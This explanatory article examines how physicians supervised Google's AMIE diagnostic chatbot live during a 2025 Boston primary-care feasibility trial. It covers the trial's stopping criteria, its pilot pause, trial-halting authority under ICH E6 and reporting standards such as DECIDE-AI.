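# Clinician oversight and safety-stopping rules in trials of diagnostic AI interviewers with real patients

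## Diagnostic dialogue agents and their first trials with patients

A diagnostic dialogue agent is an AI system that interviews a patient and proposes possible diagnoses. The patient types in ordinary language, and a large language model, the kind of software behind general-purpose chatbots, asks questions one at a time and then lists the conditions that could explain the complaint (a differential diagnosis). In the first trials with real patients, clinicians oversee these conversations and can step in. The best documented trial took place in 2025 at a primary care practice in Boston, with a Google system called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in March 2026 as a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. *The Lancet* published the reviewed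 version on 8 October 2026, and Google announced it the same day in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

Clinics collected symptoms by form long before chatbots existed. The Cornell Medical Index of 1949 captured diagnostically important facts that doctors had missed in their own interviews. But a questionnaire contains only the questions its designers wrote, in the order they chose, with at most some branching. A diagnostic dialogue agent generates its next question from the patient's last answers, the conditions still under consideration and the gaps in its information. Suppose a patient reports a dry cough. A form will include questions about how long the cough has lasted and whether there is fever. An agent can also ask these, but if the patient adds that the cough began soon after a change of blood-pressure tablets, it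 can ask which tablets, since one common class of them causes a dry cough.

This flexibility makes safety harder to guarantee in advance. A hospital committee can read every line of a questionnaire before any patient sees it, but it cannot read a conversation that has not happened yet. Reviewers therefore have to check the agent's statements before they reach the patient, while the conversation runs, or afterwards.

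### Tests on actors, and what they leave out

Google first tested AMIE with actors, using the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a format from medical education in which a student interviews an actor playing a scripted case and examiners grade the performance. Google Research's *AMIE* describes a randomised, blinded comparison between AMIE and 20 primary care physicians over 149 such cases. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024), in *Advancing AMIE towards specialist care and real-world validation*, report that AMIE did better on 52 of 58 measures. The set-up probably favoured AMIE, because the physicians had to work by text chat, which is not how they normally see patients; Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* lists later studies, also with actors, that extended the tests to managing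 disease over time and to images and clinical documents.

Actors playing patients follow a script, so they present the complaint they were assigned, their answers are consistent, and they are not ill. Real patients differ in how they express themselves, how much they understand about medicine and computers, how anxious they are and how urgently they need care. Two people who began the Boston trial wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit in their charts. One conversation turned to a pregnancy-related matter and the other to mental health. The protocol excluded both subjects, but both patients had passed screening, and their real concerns emerged only when they talked to the agent. The physicians who watched the conversations also noticed that older patients often needed long sessions, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had long medication lists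 and complicated histories.

The Boston patients also scored AMIE somewhat lower than actors had on empathy and on the handling of their concerns, and their trust in it was clearly lower. Fewer than half felt that the system would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors have little reason to worry about confidentiality because the medical history they give is fictional.

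### From asking questions to naming diagnoses

In March 2024 Fast Company reported that Google was moving AMIE from tests with actors to a real healthcare organisation, which Google did not name. Greg Corrado, a senior director at Google Research, said the system would ask what a clinician might normally ask, with a doctor standing by, and patients would receive no advice, decision or result. He called this "a safe space to get started". The magazine reasonably objected that a system can hardly choose good follow-up questions without some idea of what might be wrong. The version of AMIE that Google later built does keep a working list of diagnoses throughout the interview. Corrado's restriction was still useful because it limited what patients would be told.

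That December, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan named Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston as Google's partner. They planned for AMIE to gather information before a non-emergency visit, supervised by a doctor who could intervene at any time. They compared this to trainees talking with patients under a senior physician's supervision. They did not mention telling patients any diagnoses.

In the 2025 trial, AMIE presented possible diagnoses to patients towards the end of each conversation and, if they asked, next steps. It worded these tentatively, as matters to raise at the coming visit. AMIE also generated a full management plan, with proposed tests, treatment and follow-up, but this was for research only, and neither the patient nor the clinician at the visit saw it.

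The wider scope increased the need for supervision. If an agent that only asks questions leaves something out, the clinician can ask about it at the visit. But the agent in this trial also named diseases, and patients read its list up to five days before they saw the clinician. A bad list could frighten someone or, more dangerously, persuade someone with a serious condition to wait. Patients can't be relied on to catch such errors. Brodeur and colleagues note from earlier research that patients cannot always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate.

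Even a defensible list of possible diagnoses can upset patients. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, a report on the *Lancet* version, mentions a clinician who thought that a patient had become more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a type of blood cancer. Lymphoma may well have belonged on the list. Brodeur and colleagues cite the direct presentation of diagnoses as a particular reason for having a physician watch every conversation continuously.

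### The Boston trial in outline

The trial ran from April to November 2025 at Healthcare Associates, a Beth Israel Deaconess practice with about 40,000 patients. It covered what the clinic calls urgent care visits, which the trial's registration, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*, defines as any visit to a primary care provider for a new complaint. The clinic's triage staff had already judged that the participants did not need emergency care. Participants had to be adults with a single main complaint who spoke English as their primary language. They also had to own a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervising physician followed the text chat through a video call with screen sharing. The protocol excluded patients with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint.

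AMIE led each patient through five phases. During intake it collected basic details and the main complaint. During history taking it explored the symptoms and relevant background, adapting its questions as it went. During diagnostic validation it asked questions to distinguish between the remaining candidate diagnoses, summarised its understanding of the case and invited the patient to correct it. It then delivered its assessment, a list of possible diagnoses. In the wrap-up it checked that the patient had understood, answered further questions and sometimes revised the assessment, until the patient chose to finish. Throughout, AMIE kept an internal record containing a summary of the patient, the current differential diagnosis, the missing information and a draft management plan.

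This trial used a different version of AMIE from the one in the first actor study. Google had trained the original on simulated medical dialogues, whereas the Boston version used a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with elaborate instructions and no additional medical training. After 50 conversations the replies had become too slow, so the team switched to a faster model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only minimal loss of performance. About half of the hundred conversations therefore come from each version.

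During the study period the clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 signed the consent form and started a session. Seven dropped out because of protocol deviations or technical trouble on their side, five dropped out because the system failed, and two turned out to have a concern that fell under the exclusions. The remaining 100 finished the chat, which was the number at which the researchers had planned to stop. Of these, 98 also attended their visit. One of the other two had a telehealth appointment but was outside Massachusetts that day, which state law did not allow, and the other had recovered. Chart review found that neither was harmed by missing the visit.

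The participants were younger than the practice's usual urgent care patients. About half were under 50, while people over 60 accounted for more than half of the practice's urgent care visits in those months. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a computer probably contributed to this difference. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, and many of its authors work for Google.

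### Feasibility study and outcome trial

A feasibility study tests whether people can use an intervention safely and acceptably under real conditions. Researchers check whether patients finish the conversation, whether the technology works reliably, whether clinicians read its output, and how often someone has to step in. An outcome trial tests whether the intervention improves health, which requires a comparison group, normally formed by random assignment.

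The Boston trial was a single-arm feasibility study, so every participant used AMIE. Its primary measures were the number and type of conversations that supervisors broke off, the quality of the dialogue, and the experience of patients and clinicians. Supervisors broke off no conversations. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* also gives the number of supervisor interruptions as an example of how that study would demonstrate safety.

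Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) state in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that without a controlled comparison the study cannot support quantitative claims of efficacy. In 88 of 98 cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one that reviewers reached from the patient's chart eight weeks later, or something very close to it. This result does not show whether anybody recovered sooner or avoided a needless test. Clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in three-quarters of the surveys they returned, but nobody knows how the same visits would have gone without it. On this evidence, Google's October headline about better relationships between patients and physicians is a hypothesis that still needs testing.

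Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, argues in remarks quoted by TechTarget that researchers must show such tools to be safe and acceptable in real care before they evaluate whether the tools reduce workload. This seems right, provided that readers do not mistake evidence of safety and acceptability for evidence of reduced workload. Google has since begun a randomised study across the United States with Included Health, a healthcare provider. According to Portfolio's *Meglepő klinikai vizsgálat* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the study compares the effectiveness of AI-supported visits with that of conventional ones.

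### The vocabulary of oversight

Two different clinicians were involved in each patient's care in the Boston trial. The *AI supervisor* watched the patient's conversation with the agent and could interrupt it. The *treating clinician*, a doctor or nurse practitioner, saw the patient after the AI interview.

A *safety stop* is when a supervisor ends an interview because it has met a criterion fixed in advance. A *supervisor remark* is a correction, question or piece of advice from the supervisor that does not end the interview. It may concern a *hallucination*, a statement by the model that has no basis in the conversation or in fact. A *study pause* is when the whole trial stops recruiting while researchers review its safety data.

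Other terms come from the sorting of patients by urgency. A *red-flag symptom*, such as sudden chest pain, may signal a condition that needs urgent care. *Escalation* means passing a patient from the agent to a clinician or to emergency care. *Undertriage* occurs when the agent advises less urgent care than the patient's condition requires.

Oversight arrangements differ mainly in when a clinician sees the agent's messages. Under *live supervision*, as in Boston, a clinician follows the conversation as it happens. With *review after sending*, a clinician checks messages the patient has already received, and can only correct errors afterward. With *advice held for approval*, the agent takes the history, but a clinician must approve diagnoses and plans before the patient sees them. Google has tested a version of AMIE that holds advice for approval, using actors. In Google Research's *Enabling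 physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, a physician reviews and can edit the agent's output through a separate web interface, and need not be present during the chat.

Engineers and regulators also distinguish a *human in the loop*, who takes part in every case, from a *human on the loop*, who monitors many cases and steps in when needed. The Boston trial had humans in the loop because every conversation had its own supervising physician, even if that physician mostly watched in silence, and a treating clinician was due to see every patient within days. Peter Brodeur, the trial's co-first author, said in a press statement carried by TechTarget that the results offer a foundation for trials of when human-on-the-loop care might be appropriate. In such a trial, one physician would have to divide attention among several patients at once, which no supervisor in Boston had to do.

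## How a physician supervises an AI interview as it happens

In Boston, a supervisor watched one patient at a time. This was one of several safeguards, some of which applied before the patient started typing and others after the chat ended. To see how they fit together, suppose a woman with new lower back pain asks the practice for an urgent appointment in the summer of 2025.

### Before the chat

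The clinic's triage staff first decided whether each patient needed emergency care, and those who did never entered the trial. This step was already part of the clinic's routine, and it probably did more than any other to keep dangerous cases away from AMIE.

A research coordinator screens patients for eligibility every day. The hospital's ethics board did not allow the team to enrol anyone with a known pregnancy. Brodeur and colleagues left out mental health complaints because the earlier studies with actors had not validated AMIE for such complaints. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's registration of the trial also ruled out follow-up visits and visits to establish care with a new doctor. Every participant was already a patient of the practice, with a record there and a regular doctor. The two who missed their appointment later followed up with their regular doctors.

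Screening of this kind relies on the reason for the visit in the patient's chart, so two patients with excluded concerns still reached AMIE. Some of the 98 cases in the analysis also came close to the excluded subjects. Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the final diagnoses into the categories of a family medicine curriculum. One fell under depression and anxiety, and one under pregnancy and vaginal bleeding. These categories are broad, so neither case necessarily broke the rules (vaginal bleeding has many causes besides pregnancy). But someone may have to look into a complaint before it is clear that it belongs to an excluded field. Three more cases fell under chest pain and palpitations, about the same share as among all urgent care visits in those months. The screening therefore kept out emergencies that triage staff could recognise, but let through some complaints that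 can be signs of an emergency.

The consent process then begins with an information sheet, which the woman receives through the practice's online portal. The sheet explains the risks and states that her decision will not affect her care. A member of the team phones her, and she and a research assistant sign an electronic form. She gets 25 dollars for the session, a sum that the team doubled partway through because recruitment was slow. The process gives her time to reconsider, though it doesn't make AMIE's statements more accurate. Of the 140 people who had agreed by phone, 20 never completed the form, and six completed it but missed the session. Those who went ahead knew that a physician would be watching.

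### During the chat

On the day of the interview, the patient joins a video call from her laptop, logs in to the chat with a username and password created for the study, and shares her screen. The supervisor helps her with any set-up problems, then turns off their own camera and microphone but stays on the call.

The supervisor reads the patient's own screen, so both see each message from AMIE at about the same moment, and the supervisor cannot filter what AMIE writes. If a message is false or frightening, the patient can see it before the supervisor has finished reading it. The supervisor can only correct it quickly, presumably by switching the microphone back on and speaking to her. A quick correction is still valuable, because bad advice usually does harm when a patient acts on it, and few people act within seconds.

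Brodeur and colleagues say the supervisor observed the chat, but they don't mention access to AMIE's internal record, which included its working list of diagnoses. The team logged it for research and kept AMIE's reasoning from the treating clinicians because it was too long to read before a visit. A supervisor following a live conversation would have had even less time to read it.

Without that record, a supervisor can judge AMIE's questions but not the reasoning behind them. Back pain with new trouble passing urine can mean that something is pressing on the nerves at the base of the spine, which is an emergency. If AMIE has dropped this possibility from its list, the only sign is a missing question, which is harder to notice than a wrong statement. Showing the supervisor a short version of the working list might help. Showing AMIE's confidence probably would not, because Brodeur and colleagues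 found in a later analysis that it rose over the conversation whether or not the leading diagnosis was right.

Brodeur and colleagues do not say whether the supervisors opened the patient's medical chart. AMIE had no access to it, so if the supervisor did not read it either, an earlier cancer, which would make new back pain more worrying, would come to light only if the patient mentioned it. Emotional distress was one of the criteria for stopping a chat, but they also do not say whether patients kept their own cameras on. A supervisor may have had to judge distress from typed words alone.

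### The seven supervisors

Seven internists from the hospital supervised the interviews. All were board-certified, meaning they had completed specialist training and passed their specialty's examination. In the registration, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center calls the supervisor an "independent physician". The supervisor was independent of the patient's care but may not have been independent of the research. Some supervisors also sat on the panel of eight physicians who later graded the conversations, though they never graded ones they had overseen. The initials of all eight panelists match those of people listed as authors on the paper.

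The supervisors' safety training covered the four criteria for stopping a chat and the accompanying safety plans, which presumably set out what to do once a criterion applies, such as whom to call. Brodeur and colleagues publish neither the plans nor the training material, and the registration does not contain them. The paper's appendix includes the questionnaires for patients and treating clinicians but not the one for supervisors.

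One criterion for stepping in was the potential for clinical harm as the supervisor perceived it. An outsider cannot tell how serious an error had to look before a supervisor was supposed to intervene, or whether the seven supervisors would have agreed on that threshold. A hospital that wants to copy the protocol would need to know both. The team reviewed the supervision after a pilot with ten patients and left the protocol unchanged.

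### After the chat

When the conversation with AMIE ended, the supervisor returned on the same call to debrief the patient. The team instructed supervisors to address the patient's concerns, clarify information and correct any errors or hallucinations they had noticed. Every patient was supposed to have this debrief, even if nothing had gone wrong.

The debrief's timing matters because it could be the last thing the woman hears from a doctor until her visit, up to five days later. Knowing that a debrief will follow probably also changes what a supervisor does during the chat. A supervisor who spots a wrong date or a vague piece of advice does not have to interrupt, because they can correct it in the debrief minutes later. Without a debrief, some of those errors would require an interruption.

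The supervisor then fills in a short survey on whether a safety interruption occurred and what type it was. Supervisors completed it for every patient, while treating clinicians returned theirs for only 61%. Patients also filled in their questionnaire about AMIE after the debrief, so they rated its explanations after talking to a physician who could correct or clarify them. Their ratings may partly reflect goodwill toward the physician.

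The patient then sees her clinician, who should by now have the transcript and an automatic summary. This visit is the main chance to correct a mistake that the supervisor missed, but the process for delivering these documents was not very dependable. AMIE had no link to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. In 16 of the 60 surveys that treating clinicians returned, they reported having had no chance to read the material. No survey was returned for the other 38 visits, so it is unknown whether those clinicians had the chance. When the visit was with a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, the transcript went to the resident and not to the senior doctor who oversaw the plan.

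Brodeur and colleagues do not describe a supervisor's note in this package. If the supervisor corrected something aloud in the debrief, the treating clinician may have heard about it only if the patient passed it on. A clinician who has not read the transcript can still take a history and examine the patient, and may catch what AMIE missed. But that clinician does not know what AMIE told the patient, and will correct a false belief only if the patient brings it up.

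### What depends on the supervisor

The table groups the safeguards by whether they prevent, interrupt or repair harm, and shows what would happen to each if only the supervisor were absent.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Role | Without the supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency triage by clinic staff | Before enrolment | Prevents | Remains |
| Exclusion of known pregnancy and mental health complaints | Before enrolment | Prevents | Remains, but no clinician is there if an excluded concern comes up in the chat |
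| Consent | Before the chat | Prevents, weakly | Remains |
| Tentative wording of diagnoses, with the full management plan withheld | During the chat | Prevents | Remains |
| Live watching | During the chat | Interrupts | Disappears |
| Debrief | Straight after the chat | Repairs | Disappears |
| Supervisor's survey | Straight after the chat | Records interruptions | Disappears |
| Visit to a clinician who has the transcript | Up to five days later | Repairs | Remains |

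Without live supervision, no clinician would take part in the patient's care between triage and the visit. The woman with back pain would read a list of possible diseases at home and have no clinician to discuss it with for up to five days. The trial would also lose its count of interruptions.

A hospital could drop live observation but keep the debrief, with a physician reading each transcript afterwards and calling the patient. This would save hours of silent observation, but patients would have time to act on the AI's incorrect statements before the physician corrected them, and the physician would be late to reach a patient in distress.

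The supervisor's presence also had a preventive effect that no protocol lists, because people behave differently when they know a doctor is reading along. Brodeur and colleagues think it likely that this limited attempts to divert AMIE, for instance by confronting it with claims from the internet. Without a supervisor, AMIE would have nobody to correct it and its patients would be less guarded.

### What live supervision costs

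Each conversation needed its own physician from beginning to end. Patients began 114 sessions, so the seven supervisors averaged about 16 each. Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement "resource intensive" but don't report how many hours the physicians spent in total. AMIE's slow replies before the change of model must have added to that time.

By a rough estimate from the clinic's own figures, supervising all 1,452 urgent care visits of the study period this way would have required physicians for about eight or nine sessions every working day, in addition to the clinicians who saw the patients. Brodeur and colleagues open their paper with the worldwide shortage of primary care doctors, but under their protocol an AI interview takes more physician time than it saves unless it shortens the visit by at least as long as the supervisor spends watching. They defend live supervision as a possible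 gold standard for research, which seems fair for a first trial, but a clinic could hardly use it in its daily work.

Supervision through a shared computer screen also made participation harder for patients, because they could not use phones. Brodeur and colleagues report that roughly 7% of enrolled patients could not complete the study because of trouble with their devices. That figure is hard to reconcile with their own participant count, in which protocol deviations and patients' technical problems together account for only 6% of those who started.

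Brodeur and colleagues concede that whichever figure is right understates the barrier, because recruitment had already screened out people without a suitable computer. Those people were probably older on average and had the complicated histories in which an interviewer can most easily miss something. The safeguard therefore excluded some of the patients on whom AMIE most needed testing.

### How the supervisors described the work

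After the study, the team invited all seven supervisors to an interview, and five agreed. The interviewers asked about safety, the burden of watching patients in real time, and technical obstacles, and the researchers identified common themes from notes of the sessions. The five physicians could describe the job from experience, but they were a small group and probably sympathetic to the trial, since they worked at the hospital that ran it and some may have co-written the paper.

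Most of the burden the supervising physicians described came at the start of a session. They named logging in with the study's usernames and passwords as a main obstacle, along with setting computer permissions for the microphone and screen sharing. Patients' computer skills varied widely, and some needed step-by-step guidance, so a specialist physician might begin a session by giving technical help. Once the chat was running, patients took to it quickly and the supervisors mostly observed. Brodeur and colleagues report no comments from the supervisors about boredom, tiredness or lapses of attention, although observing a long session mostly in silence could well cause all three.

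The supervisors found AMIE's interviewing thorough and mostly consistent with their own reading of the case, and they praised it for steering unfocused accounts back to the details that mattered. They put it at the level of a resident. The treating clinicians, who saw only the transcript and summary, compared these to a third-year medical student's work. The two groups were judging different things, but hospitals supervise both residents and students.

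Their concerns were about what might happen rather than failures they had witnessed. They wondered how accurately AMIE would triage urgent cases, whether it would feed health anxiety by validating too many fears, and how useful its broad lists of diagnoses would be in complex cases. They wanted clear supervision to continue, with easier set-up and stronger safeguards for high-risk situations. They also warned that patients and clinicians might rely too heavily on AMIE, and that a clinician who had read its list might settle on one of its diagnoses too early (anchoring). Live supervision offers little protection against anchoring, because the error would happen days later, at a visit the supervisor does not attend.

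## Rules for stopping an interview and for pausing a study

The Boston supervisors worked from a list of four reasons to break off a chat:

1. immediate concern for harm to self or others;
2. significant emotional distress related to the AI interaction;
3. potential for clinical harm, as the supervisor judged it from the conversation;
4. an explicit request from the patient to end the session.

The supervisors had to stop a chat if it met any of these criteria. Google Research also says they were trained to trigger a safety stop if a chat met one criterion. They used their own judgment to decide whether a few lines of typed text met a criterion. Other people decided whether to halt the whole trial, and that decision required different evidence.

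### Applying the four criteria to a text chat

Brodeur and colleagues give no sample chats to show what does and doesn't meet each criterion. All the examples below are invented, with one clear and one borderline case for each.

The supervisor judges the risk of harm to self or others from what the patient types, and the evidence is strongest when the patient states an intention, a means and a time. In a clear case, a man who booked a visit for insomnia writes that he has saved up his sleeping tablets and will take them all tonight. The supervisor should stop the chat however well AMIE replies, because the man needs someone who can find out where he is and send help. In a borderline case, a woman with months of back pain writes that some mornings she wishes she hadn't woken up. This may be a figure of speech or a sign of suicidal thinking, and without a plan it is not plainly "immediate".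 A doctor in the room would ask her what she meant. The supervisor can wait one message to see whether AMIE does, and should take over if it asks about her back instead. Neither stop would count against AMIE, because nothing it wrote caused the danger.

Emotional distress is grounds for stopping an interview only if it is significant and related to the AI interaction. In a text chat, distress shows only in what patients write or in a sudden change in how they write. Silence is hard to interpret, because a patient who has stopped typing may be crying or looking for a pill bottle. The case is clear if AMIE lists lymphoma as one possible cause of a woman's swollen glands and she writes that she is shaking, that her father died of it and that she can't read any further. More text from AMIE is unlikely to calm her, and a physician is already on the call. The case is borderline if another patient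 reads the same list, types "Cancer? Should I be worried?" and then answers AMIE's next question. She is frightened, but she is still using the conversation and may learn from the next message how likely the disease is. Interrupting her could persuade her that the news is bad. It seems better to let the chat continue and bring up cancer in the debrief.

AMIE presented its diagnoses towards the end of the conversation, so a stop for this kind of distress cannot spare the patient the shock and only brings the debrief forward by some minutes. A supervisor also cannot respond to fear that sets in later. In the real lymphoma case that TechTarget mentions, a clinician raised the concern about the patient's anxiety, and no supervisor had stopped the chat. Requiring the distress to be linked to the AI also leaves a gap. A man who breaks down over his divorce while describing his headaches is in significant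 distress, but AMIE did not cause it. A supervisor would surely still speak to him, and would then have to decide whether to record a safety stop.

Potential for clinical harm can show in AMIE's messages or in the patient's. A clear example would be AMIE suggesting ibuprofen to a man who told it ten minutes earlier that ibuprofen once made his throat swell shut, and the man replying that he is going to get some from the kitchen. The supervisor would have to speak at once. Ending the interview would also be reasonable, because AMIE failed to account for something the patient told it and may have missed other facts too.

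A wrong dose is a borderline case. Suppose AMIE tells a woman with knee pain that she may take up to 6 grams of acetaminophen (paracetamol) a day, when the usual limit for adults is 4, and she answers that she will buy some at the weekend. Taking that much every day could damage her liver, so a literal reading of the rule requires a stop. But she has no tablets in the house and will be talking to a physician within the hour. Stopping would end her interview early and leave her clinician with an incomplete transcript. The supervisor could protect her just as well by correcting the error on the spot, or in the debrief, provided the supervisor has written it down and remembers to raise it. Errors of this kind should be uncommon because Google instructed AMIE to leave treatment plans to the clinician, but language models do not always follow instructions.

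An explicit request to end the session needs the least interpretation. If a patient types, halfway through the questions about his cough, that he does not want to go on, the supervisor does not need to make a judgment, because research participants may withdraw at any time. A patient who asks whether the chat will take much longer because she has to collect her son is a borderline case. She has not asked to stop, but she may be too polite to do so, and the supervisor or AMIE should offer her the choice. The phase of the conversation also matters. In the wrap-up phase, every chat continues until the patient chooses to finish, so "I think that's everything, thanks" is an ordinary ending there but would be an early exit during history taking.

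The four criteria measure different things. A chat stopped because the patient left to answer the door would count the same as one stopped because AMIE had nearly persuaded the patient to take a dangerous drug. Google Research presents the total of zero safety stops as evidence of AMIE's conversational safety, and with no stops, the total doesn't mix different kinds of event. Any trial that records some stops will have to report them by criterion so that readers can tell whether the software or the patient's circumstances caused them. Some early endings meet none of the criteria, such as when a chat ends because the patient turns out to be ineligible.

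### How much to leave to the supervisor's judgement

Brodeur and colleagues write that they designed the four criteria to cover a broad range of concerns and "purposely left flexibility" in what could qualify as a safety stop. The clinical-harm criterion is by far the most flexible, because almost any medical statement could harm somebody. On a few occasions the supervisors spoke to patients about clinical points, or corrected AMIE, without recording a stop, so they must have had some threshold of seriousness in mind rather than reading the criterion literally.

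The argument for a flexible rule is that nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong in a free conversation. In another invented example, a woman has booked a visit for bruises on her arm, and AMIE is asking sensible questions about how she got them. Her answers become short, and then she types that her husband has come in and is reading the screen. AMIE has written nothing false, and she has neither expressed distress nor asked to stop. But if her husband caused the bruises, the next question could put her in danger. A rule about wrong doses and missed diagnoses would not cover this, but an experienced physician with a general instruction to prevent clinical harm would probably see the problem.

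Supervisors may differ on when to stop a chat, which would make counts of stopped chats mean little. Suppose AMIE makes a serious but correctable error in 8 of 100 chats. A supervisor who stops the chat each time reports a stop rate of 8%, while one who leaves each error to the debrief reports zero, even though the software is the same and both have protected their patients. With seven supervisors in one trial, such differences may partly cancel out. They need not cancel out between trials, and comparing trials is harder still because an "intervention" can be a different act altogether. Brodeur and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the low intervention rates of earlier studies. One of those studies tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot whose overseers monitored all its responses and contacted patients after inappropriate ones or immediate safety concerns. Similar rates do not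 show similar safety when one study counts contacting a patient after a bad message and the other counts stopping a live chat.

A more exact clinical-harm rule might require the supervisor to stop the chat if AMIE has written something that would injure a patient who acted on it, and this patient has signalled that they will act on it before the debrief. That would distinguish the ibuprofen case from the acetaminophen case. To test the rule before the trial, all seven supervisors could read the same twenty invented transcripts and mark where they would step in, and the team could rewrite the rule wherever the supervisors disagreed. After the trial, a physician who had not supervised could apply the rule to the stored transcripts and look for missed stops. Such an audit is much harder with an open criterion, because a supervisor can nearly always defend a decision not to stop.

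An exact stopping rule would miss some cases, such as a woman whose husband is reading the screen. A longer list of triggers would catch more, but a supervisor can't hold thirty items in mind while following a live conversation. Precise wording can also end interviews needlessly. For example, "Stop after any wrong dose" is easy to apply, but it would end an interview over a mistake that one spoken sentence could correct.

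Much of this conflict disappears if the team separates the decision to stop from the record of it. The supervisor can keep an open criterion for the decision, since a precise definition doesn't help a patient in danger. The survey afterwards can be exact, asking what the error was, how badly it could have hurt a patient who acted on it, whether the debrief would have come in time, and whether the supervisor considered stopping and decided against it. The last question would be especially useful in a trial with no stops, because ten chats that supervisors nearly stopped would suggest something quite different about the software than none.

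### From one interview to the whole trial

A safety stop protects the patient in the chat. One physician decides on it within seconds, based on that one conversation. A study pause protects people who have not yet enrolled, and the people deciding on it have days to do so and can read everything collected so far.

A single event may justify both stopping an interview and pausing the study. If AMIE recommends a drug to a patient who has said he is allergic to it, the supervisor ends the chat, and the investigators then have to ask whether it could happen again. A doctor who overlooks an allergy at the end of a long shift may never repeat the mistake. Software is more likely to repeat it, because the same model interviews every patient in the trial with the same instructions, including any flaws in them.

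An interview that ends early does not always call for pausing the study. If four patients quit because the replies are slow, the team has a reason to fix the servers but little reason to review safety. Conversely, a trial may need to pause even though no supervisor has stopped an interview, if someone reads the transcripts and finds a danger that the supervisor missed.

Brodeur and colleagues began with a pilot of ten patients and then paused recruitment, as their protocol required. Study staff at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston reviewed all the data, including the chat transcripts, to make sure the safety supervision was effective. The team then resumed recruitment without changing the protocol.

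The pause did not depend on what happened in the ten conversations. This is a strength, because nobody had to argue for a pause or admit a failure to get one. Reading complete transcripts is also a better check than counting stops, since a count misses the moments when a supervisor should have intervened and did not.

However, the study's own staff carried out the review, and they presumably wanted the trial to go ahead. Brodeur and colleagues do not say what finding would have kept recruitment closed or who had the authority to reopen it. The only numerical limit they describe is on the size of the study.

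The pilot also had more protective conditions than the rest of the study. All ten patients were to see one of five attending physicians, doctors who have finished their training. Of the 100 patients who completed a chat in the study, 38 had a visit scheduled with a resident or a nurse practitioner instead. The pilot also tested only the original version of AMIE. The model was changed mid-trial, and Brodeur and colleagues describe no second pause to read the first transcripts from the new version. Pausing for a few days to read ten transcripts would have been an easy way to check it.

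### Who can halt a trial

For trials of medicines, the main reference is ICH E6, a standard of conduct that regulators and the drug industry agreed on through the International Council for Harmonisation. The current European text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), which covers the two kinds of stopping separately. It lists discontinuing one participant's treatment among the topics that a protocol should cover, and it has a section on the premature termination or suspension of a trial under the investigator's responsibilities.

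Several parties can stop a trial. The investigator, who leads the research at a hospital, can stop enrolling patients there at any time. The sponsor, the organisation responsible for the trial as a whole, can stop it at every site. An ethics board can suspend or withdraw its approval, and the research must then stop. In Boston, the ethics board was the hospital's Committee on Clinical Investigations, which had approved the protocol.

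A data monitoring committee is a group of experts outside the study team who review the results as they accumulate, sometimes including data that the investigators are not allowed to see. The committee usually recommends whether the trial should continue, change or stop, and the sponsor decides. Sponsors rarely ignore its advice, because they would have to explain themselves to regulators and ethics boards. Brodeur and colleagues do not mention such a committee.

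The standard does not clearly cover AI interviewers. The European Medicines Agency applies it to trials of "investigational products", and a footnote equates these with drugs, medicines, vaccines and biological products but does not mention software. Its principles, including oversight in proportion to risk, are still a sensible model. A study of 100 people, each with a physician watching and a visit within days, probably does not need the full committee of a large drug trial. One or two physicians from outside the team, with access to the pilot transcripts and the power to keep recruitment closed, would have been proportionate and would have addressed the obvious concern about staff reviewing their own study.

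A second annex to the standard, which takes effect in Europe in January 2027, covers remotely collected data and trial activities that health professionals carry out within ordinary practice. The Boston trial involved both, so the annex may be more useful to future teams than the older text, although it too was written with medicines in mind.

### What early trials should report about safety

Readers can judge a stopping rule only if the researchers publish how it worked. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, list 27 items that a report on an early trial of medical AI should contain at a minimum. They developed the guideline, called DECIDE-AI, through a consensus process with 151 experts from 18 countries.

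Several items concern safety. Researchers should describe how they defined and identified significant errors and malfunctions, and how they identified, analysed and minimised risks to patients. In the results, they should list significant errors in the AI's recommendations, in the software and hardware around it, and by its users. For each error, they should give the rate, the apparent cause, whether anyone could correct it, and any significant effect it might have had on care. They should also report any observed harm, including indirect harm, and discuss what the results indicate about the system's safety.

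Brodeur and colleagues followed a different checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, which covers studies of language models. By the standard of DECIDE-AI, they report their methods well but their errors in too little detail. They name the criteria, explain the live supervision and the debrief, and describe the pilot. However, they give each of the supervisors' remarks only part of a sentence and don't explain what caused the problem. They also don't say what failed in the five sessions that system failures cut short, or when in the conversation it failed. The timing matters for safety if a system can fail just after showing a patient a list of diseases.

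In another item, Vasey and colleagues ask researchers to report when and why they changed the AI during a study, and whether outcomes changed afterwards. The experts disagreed over whether such changes are acceptable. Changes can make the results of a large comparative trial impossible to interpret, but in an early study they let developers improve the system, provided the developers make the changes safely and report them openly. Brodeur and colleagues report when and why they changed models, but their main results pool the conversations from both versions, so readers cannot tell whether supervisors had more to correct after the change.

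DECIDE-AI has no item specifically on stopping rules, perhaps because it covers software that supports a clinician's decision rather than software that talks to a patient while a clinician watches. Vasey and colleagues also warn that it sets standards only for reporting, and that a team can follow it fully and still have run a poor study. A trial could therefore comply fully without having a rule for pausing the study.

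### A numerical rule and its blind spots

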